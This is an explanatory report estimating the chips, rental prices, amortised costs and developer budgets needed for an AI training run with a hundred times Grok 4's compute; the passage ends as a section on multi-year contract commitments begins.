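# Can a developer afford a hundredfold increase in training compute? Budgets, chip supply and the price of accelerators

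## What a hundredfold increase in training compute means

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. These are mostly additions and multiplications of decimal numbers, called floating-point operations, or FLOP. Because the totals are so large, people write them in powers of ten, so 5e26 FLOP is a 5 followed by 26 zeros. According to Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026), an Italian translation of a New York Times article, OpenAI needed about 1.8e19 operations to train GPT-1 in 2018, 2.1e25 for GPT-4 in 2023 and nearly 1e27 for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026. The total grew more than 50 million times in eight years.

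Developers keep enlarging their training runs because larger runs have tended to produce better models. This pattern has held well enough over the past decade that they treat more compute as a fairly dependable way to improve a model. Scaling laws describe the pattern with fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, its training data or its training compute. A hundredfold increase is roughly what OpenAI historically made with each whole-numbered GPT generation, with GPT-5 as the exception, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

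Epoch AI is a nonprofit institute that estimates how much compute, hardware and money goes into AI, and most of the public numbers come from it. In a 2024 analysis of power, chip manufacturing, data and communication delays, Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2e29 FLOP would likely be technically feasible by 2030. It left open whether anyone would pay for one, which it thought would depend on a willingness to invest hundreds of billions of dollars. Researchers have paid less attention to whether a single developer could afford it and how such a large order would affect chip prices.

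### Chips, speed and hours

Developers train AI models on accelerators, which are chips built for AI arithmetic. The main ones are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Each chip's rated speed, in FLOP per second, depends on the number format. Numbers stored in 8 bits are less precise than those stored in 16, as Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?* explains, but a chip can process more of them per second. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, performs about 1e15 FLOP per second at 16 bits and about 2e15 at 8 bits.

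A new chip may do several times the work of an old one, so computing capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents rather than raw chip counts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates these by dividing a chip's peak speed at 8 bits by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. The ratio for Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI chose the H100 because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and 8 bits because it understands that the major labs now train and run models in that format. It warns that the measure compares specifications on paper, and real performance can differ.

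No run gets the full rated speed, because chips sit idle for part of the time while data moves between them. Utilisation is the share of the rated speed that a run actually achieves. Putting the pieces together gives an identity that is simple but does most of the work in any estimate of this kind:

> training compute = number of chips × rated speed × utilisation × time

Epoch AI estimates, for example, that xAI trained Grok 4, released in July 2025, with 246 million H100-hours (the number of chips multiplied by the hours each one ran) and a total of about 5e26 FLOP. That works out to about 5.6e14 FLOP per second for each chip, which is 28% of the H100's rated speed at 8 bits or 56% of its rated speed at 16 bits. A utilisation figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which rating it uses. For a very large run, about 30% of the 8-bit rating seems a reasonable assumption.

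Utilisation could easily be lower or higher. Nvidia recently demonstrated new training software on 12,288 of its GB300 chips and reached 1.06e15 FLOP per second on each, according to *Nvidia разогнала обучение ИИ-моделей до 13 эксафлопс на 12 288 ускорителях* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT. Chips of that generation have an 8-bit rating of around 5e15, so this would be a utilisation of about 20% for 8-bit training and about 40% for 16-bit. Speed also depends on the workload. In the same tests, each chip reached 1.26e15 when the model trained on sequences of 8,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and 0.88e15 on sequences of a million. Utilisation directly affects the cost of training, since halving it doubles the number of chips a developer needs.

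The identity also helps to explain past growth. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* reports Epoch AI's breakdown for frontier models since 2018: the number of chips grew about 1.7 times a year, the length of runs 1.5 times and the speed of each chip 1.4 times. These multiply to about 3.6 times a year, somewhat below the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI measures for language models since 2020, so the breakdown is only a rough guide. Runs also cannot keep getting longer. In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI assumed runs of two to nine months and considered runs of more than a year unlikely, because a developer would rather start again with better algorithms than finish with old ones. Once run length stops growing, more of the growth in compute has to come from chips.

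The second identity turns chips into money:

> cost = number of chips × hours × price per chip-hour

For Grok 4, Epoch AI multiplied the 246 million H100-hours by a rental price of $1.90 to $2.20 and got about $490 million. A second method, which counts the cost of the share of the chips' useful life that the run consumed and adds electricity, also gave $490 million. Both methods estimate the cost of using the chips for one run, not the cost of building the site that houses them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the capital cost of the Texas site where OpenAI trained Astra at $31.2 billion, although OpenAI can use that site for many other runs.

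### A hundred times what, and by when?

"A hundred times more compute" is a precise quantity only once somebody has specified the baseline, the deadline and what grows a hundredfold. People who disagree about whether such an increase is affordable have sometimes just made different assumptions about these.

The baseline alone can move the answer by a factor of more than 40:

| Baseline | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | A hundred times as much |
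|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1e25 | 2.1e27 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5e26 | 5e28 |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | nearly 1e27 | nearly 1e29 |

A training run with a hundred times GPT-4's compute would need only a little over twice as much as Astra used, and OpenAI could supply most of that by running Astra's chips for twice as long. Increasing Astra's own compute a hundredfold would be a project on the scale of a national infrastructure programme.

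The estimates are also imprecise, because the large companies mostly keep their training details private. In its list of models above 1e25 FLOP, Epoch AI gives Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet a central value of 3.4e25 and a range from 1.1e25 to 1.0e26. It bases that range on little more than Anthropic's remark that the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars. A run of 1e28 FLOP would be 100 times the top of that range and about 900 times the bottom.

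What a hundredfold increase requires also depends on the deadline. A developer that wants to start next month can only use accelerators that already exist (the stock). With two years' notice, it can also order chips made in that time (the flow), and with five, manufacturers can build new factories. Chips improve in the meantime. Heffernan reports an Epoch AI finding that computing performance per dollar spent on AI chips has risen roughly 49% a year since 2023. If that continued and supply were not a constraint, a hundred times the compute would cost about 45 times as much in two years and about 14 times as much in five.

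A hundredfold increase also sounds less unusual when spread over several years. At Epoch AI's growth rate of five times a year, compute rises a hundredfold in just under three years, which would put a run 100 times the size of Grok 4 in mid-2028. But the largest runs with public estimates have fallen behind that pace. Astra came 14 months after Grok 4 and has roughly twice its compute, while the trend implied more than six times. If compute grew fivefold a year from Astra, a run of that size would arrive in early 2029. There may be larger runs that nobody outside the companies has estimated.

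The third blank is what gets multiplied, which could be the FLOP of one training run or the developer's whole fleet. A developer's fleet is all the compute it uses for research, training and serving customers, whether or not it owns the chips. Oracle, for example, owns the chips that OpenAI uses at Abilene. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's fleet was 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, when the world total was the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. OpenAI's share was therefore two to three million H100-equivalents. A hundred times that would be ten to fifteen times all the AI compute in the world at that date, which no budget could have bought. A hundred times one run is much smaller, because a single run uses only part of a fleet for a few months.

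A developer's total spending on compute can rise even as the compute used to train its newest model falls. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, while OpenAI's total spending on research compute, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. The capacity of a large data centre doesn't show how large a single training run will be either. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the biggest site of the time could complete more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4 every month. But a developer may well prefer to use that capacity for hundreds of experiments.

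Some people instead count compute after adjusting for better algorithms, and often call the result "effective compute". Suppose a developer uses ten times as many operations as before and also finds a method that needs only a tenth of the operations for the same result. Its effective compute has risen a hundredfold, but it has to pay for only ten times as many operations. Epoch AI estimates that the training methods behind "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, let developers cut pre-training (the first and traditionally by far the largest stage of training) roughly tenfold for the same performance. In its illustration, $200 million of pre-training plus $2 million of later training becomes $20 million plus $2 million. Epoch AI calls the factor rough, and it varies with the benchmark. Effective compute may be the better guide to what a model can do,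 but raw FLOP is the right measure for a question about chips and money, because a better algorithm doesn't require more hardware to be made.

### The reference run

In the reference run, one developer uses 5e28 FLOP over 180 days. That is 100 times as many raw operations as Grok 4 took, and it covers only the final training run, not the experiments that lead up to it. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* examined a run of the same size over about 100 days. Extending it to 180 days reduces the number of chips the developer needs at any one time and keeps the run within the two to nine months that Epoch AI considers normal.

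Grok 4 was the obvious baseline when Epoch AI chose it. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a forecasting question that opened that September, cites it as the largest model to date by Epoch AI's estimates. Epoch AI's summary of its findings still listed it as the largest known run a year later.

In October 2026, the New York Times published a figure of nearly 1e27 FLOP for GPT-6 Astra, and Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un’intelligenza artificiale?* (2026) traces the numbers to Epoch AI's estimates. The figure fits what OpenAI has disclosed. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports the company's statement that Astra was its largest training run ever and took more than 100,000 GPUs. At 30% utilisation, 100,000 chips rated at 5e15 FLOP per second would reach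 1e27 FLOP in about 77 days, or about five months with 16-bit arithmetic, and both are plausible lengths for a training run.

So the reference run is about 50 times the largest run with a public estimate, and a true hundredfold increase on that run, Astra, would be about twice the size of the reference run. Grok 4 is still the more useful baseline because Epoch AI has published its chip-hours, rental prices and cost, so anyone can check each step of the multiplication. Epoch AI cautions, however, that the chip-hours rest largely on vague public statements from xAI. Switching to the Astra baseline doubles the compute and, at the same speed, utilisation and duration, doubles the number of chips, though the price may change as the number rises.

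### Why the bill does not simply grow a hundredfold

A sensible first estimate of the reference run's cost is $49 billion, 100 times Grok 4's $490 million. It assumes that the price stays at two dollars per H100-hour for all 24.6 billion hours.

For Grok 4 the assumption was harmless. Spread over 180 days, its chip-hours come to about 57,000 H100s, or 0.3% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, which is too small an order to affect the price much. The reference run would need between five and six million H100-equivalents for the same 180 days, more than a quarter of that stock. The stock has grown since, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that it grew 2.6 times in a year. But even after another year of growth at that rate, the run would take up about a ninth of the world's AI compute, and owners or tenants already have plans for most of it. The buyer would have to outbid them or pay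 manufacturers to produce more than they had intended. Either would raise the price, and a buyer that rents everything at the market price pays the increase on every hour.

The price multiple is the price after a large order divided by the price before it. As an illustration, a multiple of 1.5 would raise the $49 billion to about $74 billion, and a multiple of 2 would raise it to $98 billion. Large customers often negotiate discounts, which would lower the multiple, although a seller has little reason to offer one when it can already sell everything it makes. The multiple also depends on the deadline, because suppliers with several years' notice can expand production instead of rationing what they have.

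This suggests first sizing the reference run in chips, costing it at current prices and comparing that cost with what one developer could spend. The next step is to compare the number of chips needed with the existing stock, the flow of new chips and the part of each that a new buyer could obtain. The price can be corrected only after that comparison, and recent accelerator shortages offer some evidence on how far prices move. Earlier forecasts of a hundredfold jump, including one from 2020, test whether this kind of reasoning works. Conclusions that pass that test limit how far anyone can extend a scaling law with the available chips and money.

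## How many chips the run needs and what it costs at current prices

The $49 billion estimate for the reference run comes from scaling up Grok 4's chip-hours, which are uncertain. A separate estimate based on the speed of a single H100 is easier to check and considerably higher.

NVIDIA's datasheet lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That speed assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero, but large training runs don't normally use it. The speed without sparsity is half as high, according to the University of Tübingen's *H100* specification page, or 9.89e14 FLOP per second.

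A utilisation of 40% is a reasonable starting assumption at 16 bits. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model in that format, and by Epoch AI's figures it used 16,000 H100s for 72 days to perform about 4e25 FLOP. That works out to 4.0e14 FLOP per second for each chip, or 41% of the rating. The rest is multiplication and division:

> work per chip: 9.89e14 FLOP per second × 0.40 × 15.6 million seconds (180 days) ≈ 6.15e21 FLOP
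>
> chips: 5e28 ÷ 6.15e21 ≈ 8.13 million H100s
>
> chip-hours: 8.13 million × 4,320 hours ≈ 35.1 billion
>
> rent: 35.1 billion × $2.35 ≈ $82 billion

The $49 billion estimate is lower than the $82 billion one because, judging from Grok 4's figures, each chip did about 40% more work per hour, and because Epoch AI priced each chip-hour at around $2 instead of $2.35.

Nobody could rent 8.1 million H100s. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had sold four million chips of the H100's generation outside China by October 2025. The H100 is a useful unit for this estimate because its speed and price are well documented, but a real run of this size would have to rely heavily on newer chips.

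### Which rental price to use

The $2.35 is the rate for a one-year H100 contract in March 2026, up from $1.70 the previous October, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers every month to find the rate. It prefers contract rates to posted ones because most rentals run for at least six months at privately negotiated prices. Providers may also leave a posted price unchanged for months, even when they have no chips left to rent at it.

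EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives an "implied" H100 price of $2.95 an hour on 28 November 2026, which would raise the bill to about $104 billion. EconoTimes doesn't name the index behind this price, and an implied price may not match what a large customer pays on a one-year contract, so some of the increase since March could come from comparing two kinds of price.

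The cost of the reference run depends heavily on which measure of H100 rental prices is used. In mid-October, an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The run would cost $96 billion at the first rate and $124 billion at the second.

### How the answer changes with the assumptions

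The table changes one assumption at a time, except in the second 8-bit row, which also lowers utilisation. Spring rates are $2.35 for the H100 and $3.68 for the B200, a chip from Nvidia's next generation. November rates are $2.95 and $9.52.

| Case | Chips needed | Chip-hours | Rent at spring 2026 rates | Rent at November 2026 rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case (H100, 16-bit, 40%, 180 days) | 8.1 million | 35.1 billion | $82 billion | $104 billion |
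| 8-bit training at 40% of the 8-bit rating | 4.1 million | 17.6 billion | $41 billion | $52 billion |
| 8-bit training at 30% of the 8-bit rating | 5.4 million | 23.4 billion | $55 billion | $69 billion |
| 270 days instead of 180 | 5.4 million | 35.1 billion | $82 billion | $104 billion |
| 30% utilisation at 16 bits | 10.8 million | 46.8 billion | $110 billion | $138 billion |
| B200s instead of H100s | 3.5 million | 15.3 billion | $56 billion | $145 billion |

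Training in 8-bit format doubles the H100's rated speed, but it halves the bill only if utilisation stays the same, and utilisation will probably fall. A chip that finishes its arithmetic sooner spends a larger share of its time waiting for data, and developers usually keep the calculations most sensitive to rounding errors at higher precision. Grok 4's figures imply utilisation of 28% of the 8-bit rating, and Nvidia's recent tests on its GB300 chips reached about 20%. At 30% the saving is a third, and at 20% there is none. Developers have probably already made much of any saving, since Epoch AI understands that the major labs now train in 8-bit format.

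Utilisation at 16 bits could also be lower than 40%. Llama 3.1 405B is decent evidence of what a cluster of 16,000 chips can achieve, but the reference run needs about 500 times as many, probably spread over many sites. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis suggests that delays inside the chips and between them would not make a run impossible until somewhere between 3e30 and 1e32 FLOP. The reference run needs only 5e28, so it seems technically possible, but this limit doesn't determine how much time its chips would waste. Each percentage point of utilisation lost from 40% adds roughly $2 billion to the rent.

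### How long a run can last

Extending the run from 180 to 270 days cuts the number of chips needed by a third but leaves the total rent unchanged, because the chip-hours stay the same. This helps a developer that can't get enough chips or power at once, but it doesn't save money unless the smaller order gets a better price.

Training runs have been getting longer, although most have been shorter than 180 days. Llama 3.1 405B took 72 days, and outsiders have speculated that GPT-4 took about 100. Epoch AI looked at 38 language models from 2020 onwards, each among the five largest at its release, and found that training time grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year. It also estimates that runs longer than about 8.6 months (range 6.1 to 14.2) don't make economic sense. On current trends, the largest runs would reach that limit around May 2027 (range August 2025 to September 2029).

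A simple formula gives the limit. Suppose that a model has to be ready on a fixed date and the developer has a fixed sum to spend on chips. A run of L years has more time to compute but starts L years before the deadline, with the hardware and methods of that moment. If hardware and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g, the useful result is proportional to

> L × e^(−gL)

which is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and that hardware delivers 1.35 times as much per dollar. Together that is about a fourfold improvement a year, so g is about 1.4 and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

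By the same formula, a longer run gains little. A 270-day run performs 50% more raw operations than a 180-day run on the same chip budget, but it is only about 6% more useful after accounting for improvements in hardware and algorithms. A year-long run is no better than one that starts six months later and finishes on the same day.

In practice, this limit is somewhat flexible. Epoch AI thinks developers can add new chips during a run with some engineering effort. Changing the algorithm halfway is harder. If the formula left out hardware progress, the best length would rise to about 11 months. Faster algorithmic progress would shorten it, and Epoch AI's range for that progress is two to six times a year.

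### Whether newer chips are cheaper

SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists the B200 at $3.68 an hour in April 2026. Because the B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100, that is $1.60 for each H100-equivalent hour. At that price, using B200s instead of H100s cuts the cost of the run by about a third.

By November the H100 had become cheaper than the B200 for the same amount of work. That work cost about $4.10 on a B200, at $9.52 an hour, and $2.95 on an H100. The April and November figures come from different indices, so the true rise in B200 prices may be smaller, but it was certainly large. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites data from Ornn, a firm that tracks rental prices, showing B200 rates rose 120% over the first part of the year.

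The H200 does arithmetic at about the same speed as the H100, and its main improvement is more memory (141 gigabytes instead of 80). Yet in November it rented for $6.88, more than twice as much as the H100, which suggests that renters are paying for the memory. Companies need a lot of memory to serve large models to customers, so a developer that rents newer chips for training may be bidding against companies that need the extra memory more than it does.

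Newer chips are still much cheaper per operation for a developer that can buy them at the manufacturer's price. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB200 systems cost $33,000 to $42,000 per chip, and each chip is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. That comes to roughly $13,000 to $17,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with $22,000 to $30,000 for an H100 or H200 in 2025.

### Mixing up 8-bit and 16-bit speeds

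The estimate of 8.1 million H100s uses 16-bit speeds, while Epoch AI defines an H100-equivalent by 8-bit speed. The chip count is roughly the same under either definition because, as Epoch AI points out, halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's speed. A chip that is 2.5 times as fast as an H100 in one format is therefore about 2.5 times as fast in the other.

The error arises when someone converts H100-equivalents back into FLOP. At 40% utilisation, the reference run needs chips with a combined 16-bit rating of 8.0e21 FLOP per second. The 20 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025 have a combined rating of 2.0e22 at 16 bits and 4.0e22 at 8 bits. The run would take up 41% of them, based on the 16-bit rating. Dividing the 16-bit requirement by the 8-bit total wrongly gives 20%, and using a rating with sparsity would halve that again.

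This mistake is easy to make because the main sources use different conventions. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), for example, measures large clusters in 16-bit FLOP per second.

### Three ways of counting the cost

The cost of a run's chips can be counted as the rent for the length of the run, the full purchase price, or the amortised cost, which includes only the value the chips lose during the run. Epoch AI's second method for Grok 4 used amortised cost. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) applied all three measures to past models. It estimated that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, but that the amortised cost of the run, including energy, was only $40 million. Estimates based on rental prices were, on average, about twice as high as amortised ones.

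Their formula for the amortised cost of hardware is

> value of a chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.32 reflects the speed at which better hardware makes old chips less valuable. A chip loses about 28% of its value in its first year at this rate.

The reference run's 8.13 million chips would cost about $256 billion, or about $31,500 each, including the network that links the servers. This assumes Epoch AI's average 2025 price of about $25,600 for an H100 or H200, plus the 23% that Cottier and colleagues add for the network. The amortised cost for 180 days is about $40 billion. Electricity adds about $5 billion if each installed H100 draws 1,700 watts with its supporting equipment and power costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour.

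| Measure | Cost of the reference run on H100s |
|---|---|
| Amortised hardware and electricity | about $45 billion |
| Rent for 180 days at $2.35 an hour | about $82 billion |
| Rent for one year at $2.35 an hour | about $167 billion |
| Purchase of the hardware | about $256 billion |

The third row is included because the $2.35 rate requires a one-year commitment. SemiAnalysis reports that most large companies specializing in AI chip rental want contracts of at least a year and prefer two or three. A developer that needed the chips for only 180 days would have to use them for something else afterwards, sublet them or pay for idle machines. AI labs' largest contracts last four or five years and typically cover 50 to 100 megawatts. Since 100 megawatts can power about 48,000 GB300s, the reference run would need nearly 70 contracts of 100 megawatts each.

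The purchase price is how much money a developer has to raise before the run starts. This figure is probably too low for 2026, because server makers raised their prices sharply in January after memory became more expensive. The amortised cost is what the run itself uses up, provided the developer has other work for the chips afterwards.

When chips are scarce, however, the amortised figure can understate what a developer gives up by training. An owner who could rent out 8.1 million H100s at $2.95 an hour each would forgo $104 billion of income by using them for the reference run instead. The assumption that chips steadily lose value also fits 2026 poorly, because even the A100, which Nvidia first shipped in 2020, became more expensive to rent during the year.

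### Costs beyond the chips

A developer that builds its own sites has to pay for much more than chips. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion and its operating expenses at $0.9 billion a year. With the same format, utilisation and duration as the starting case, the reference run would need about 3.25 million GB200s. If these needed the same space and power as GB300s, the run would require about 6.8 gigawatts and $257 billion of construction and equipment. The chips would account for $107 billion to $137 billion of that, or around half.

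Most of the remainder goes to servers, networking, buildings and electrical equipment. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports an analysis by the research firm Bernstein in which mechanical and electrical systems make up close to a third of total spending. These items usually outlast the chips, so their share of the cost of a single run is smaller than their share of the construction cost.

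Epoch AI calculates that the same type of site costs $8.5 billion per gigawatt per year, including energy, maintenance, labour, taxes and the cost of capital. A run using 6.8 gigawatts for 180 days would therefore cost about $28 billion. This figure depends heavily on how long the servers and network remain useful. It would be about $43 billion if they lasted only three years and about $23 billion if they lasted seven. All of these estimates are well below the rental figures, partly because they exclude a rental provider's profit.

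Electricity is a small part of the bill, but a developer may also have to pay for the infrastructure that supplies it. Epoch AI's cost model assumes that the site draws all its power from the grid, and Epoch notes that on-site generation would probably make the facility more expensive. In its 2024 analysis, Epoch expected the power infrastructure for a large run to cost around 40% as much as the chips by 2030. It also expected new gas or solar supply to take three to five years to arrange.

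Staff would make up a much smaller share of the reference run's cost than they did for earlier models. They accounted for 29% to 49% of the development costs of the four models that Cottier and colleagues studied in detail, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, but a run with 100 times the compute doesn't need 100 times the researchers. Google credited 941 people on Gemini Ultra. If all of them had worked on it full-time for a year at the study's median pay of $330,000, they would have cost about $310 million, or 0.4% of the reference run's $82 billion. Even ten times that amount would add less than 4%.

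Experiments and failed attempts could add far more. Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as the final run. If that held for the reference run, the total at $2.35 an hour would be between $99 billion and $330 billion. The upper end is probably too high, because the evidence comes from much smaller projects such as GPT-3, and developers can do many of their experiments on small models whose cost doesn't grow with the final run. The cost of a failure at full scale is harder to reduce. Developers save copies of the model during training, so a broken chip wastes little money, but a flaw in the training method discovered halfway through could waste $41 billion.

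## How much a developer can spend on one training run

Renting H100s for the reference run would cost about $82 billion at the March 2026 rate. Whether a developer can afford that depends partly on how it gets its chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Google and Meta own very large fleets and let their AI laboratories use part of them. A renter needs enough cash or credit to cover a lease, whereas an owner has to buy chips in advance or take them from other work.

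### Developers that rent

Anthropic's finances are the better documented of the two because it had to publish a prospectus to go public in November 2026. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter and an annualised rate of $81 billion at the end of October. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, but Sacra reports that its operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash over the first nine months of the year.

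The share sale brought in much more, about $107 billion in total, of which the founders received roughly $2 billion for their own shares. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic sold 956 million shares at $83 each and planned a further $26 billion of private placements, which comes to about $105 billion before fees. At the end of June, Anthropic still held $131.7 billion of the $141.1 billion it had raised until then, according to the prospectus figures in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. It had about $132 billion at the end of September, so the share sale would take it to around $237 billion if it had spent nothing since.

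Much of that money is already committed. Anthropic disclosed $895.4 billion of contracts and leases, almost all for data centres and chips, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). About $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, and about $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. About $213.8 billion of the total isn't firm, because it is subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing and regulatory approval.

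OpenAI's figures are less reliable because most come from leaked documents or unnamed sources. It had revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion in 2025, according to documents obtained by the journalist Ed Zitron (Jacobs, *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*). PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) relays press reports of an investor presentation that put third-quarter revenue at about $10 billion and the operating loss at $10.9 billion.

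Reports of OpenAI's annualised revenue range from $50 billion to $70 billion. Reuters' sources gave $50 billion as the rate in October and $70 billion as a projection for the end of the year, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). The $50 billion figure fits the third-quarter revenue much better.

OpenAI raised $122 billion in March and held more than $73 billion in cash and securities after the first quarter, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*. Reuters' *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that the company is on track to burn $45 billion this year and another $40 billion in 2027. It burned only $3.7 billion of this year's total in the first quarter, so burning the remaining $41.3 billion would leave it with roughly $32 billion at the end of the year,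 before any new funding. Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд* reports that OpenAI's latest round has raised $11 billion so far and could reach $20 billion.

OpenAI's compute spending is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists reported cloud spending of $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI puts OpenAI's commitment for 2026 at about $50 billion.

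### Developers that own their chips

Meta (2026) reported third-quarter revenue of $64.6 billion and expects capital expenditures of $135 billion to $145 billion for the year. It had $82.45 billion in cash and securities, about what renting the compute for the run would cost. But its capital spending that quarter was $34.9 billion, more than the $32.8 billion in cash its operations brought in. Meta would therefore have to pay for a very large run by cancelling other projects, using its reserves or raising money. It is creating a class of non-voting shares that it could sell to help pay for one, according to The Business Times' *Meta boosts bet on AI with spending outlook, new stock class* (2026).

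Google has announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). That would nearly cover the run's rent. After their first-quarter results, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026. Meta accounted for around $140 billion of that, so the other three average about $195 billion each.

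These figures come from company statements, so they are more reliable than OpenAI's numbers, but they cover more than an AI laboratory's budget. The chips also run advertising systems and serve cloud customers, and much of the money goes to buildings and power equipment.

### Why total compute spending is not the budget for one run

Developers spend most of their compute budgets on work other than final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, of which $2 billion went to serving users and $5 billion to research and development. Only about $500 million of the $5 billion paid for the final runs of released models, mostly GPT-4.5. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

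The estimate counts models that OpenAI released between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, and it excludes trial runs done to prepare for the final one. It relies on press reports that are hard to interpret. They gave $3 billion for training compute and a separate $1 billion for research compute that OpenAI spread over "multiple years" in its accounts.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, checked whether OpenAI was unusual by looking at MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their research compute spending when they went public. They estimated that final runs took 22.6% of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its Hailuo video models, whose training cost is very uncertain. Three companies are not much evidence,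 but final runs took a minority of the spending at all of them.

More recent figures divide spending only between research and serving. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two in 2025. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). About $2.4 billion of that went to serving paying customers and at least $5.9 billion to training, research and internal use. Anthropic doesn't disclose how much it spends on final training runs.

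If OpenAI divides its $50 billion for 2026 in the same proportions as in 2025, and final training runs take the same share of research compute as in 2024, those runs would get about $2.4 billion. The reference run costs 34 times as much.

The share could rise for a much larger run. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about rapid AI progress, projects that a leading company will devote about 20% of its compute to training runs in 2027. Even at that share, a developer would have to spend $410 billion on compute in a year to fund an $82 billion run, about eight times OpenAI's figure for 2026.

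OpenAI's own long-range plan is smaller than that. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, citing The Information, reports that early in 2026 OpenAI expected to spend $665 billion on training and running models through 2030, nearly $440 billion of it on training. The reference run would take 19% of that training money. If only a tenth of the training money went to final runs, all of OpenAI's final runs through 2030 would together cost about half as much as the reference run.

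### What training takes from paying customers

A developer can also train on chips that it would otherwise use to serve customers. Anthropic reported that its customers want more compute than it has, so it would lose sales by moving chips to training.

Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of how much it would lose by moving compute from serving customers to training. In the first half of 2026, it earned about $6.80 of revenue for each dollar it spent on serving customers. It kept 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs, partner fees and marketing. Moving a dollar's worth of compute to training would therefore lose it about $4.50, in addition to the dollar it pays for the compute either way. This is an average. Moving the first chips would probably lose it less, because it could start by limiting free users, but the loss could be larger if customers left for a competitor and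 didn't come back.

The bigger obstacle is that Anthropic has far too little serving compute to divert. Over half a year, about the length of the reference run, its serving costs were 3% of the run's rent, and its entire compute bill was 11%. OpenAI also has too little compute. The run needs 8.1 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI now estimates that OpenAI used about 1.74 million at the end of 2025, somewhat fewer than Epoch's earlier estimates implied. The five largest laboratories together used only about 6.1 million.

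Companies that own their chips have larger fleets to draw on, but they also give up income when they use those chips for training. Google has a contract to supply Anthropic with at least $121.3 billion of compute by July 2033, and it can't use the same chips for its own run. Meta hasn't yet launched its Muse assistant worldwide, partly because it needs so much computing power. A training run of this size would worsen Meta's shortage of compute.

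### The commitment problem

So far the budget has only had to cover 180 days of rent. In practice, suppliers of large clusters usually want multi-year contracts, so the developer has to keep paying after the run ends.

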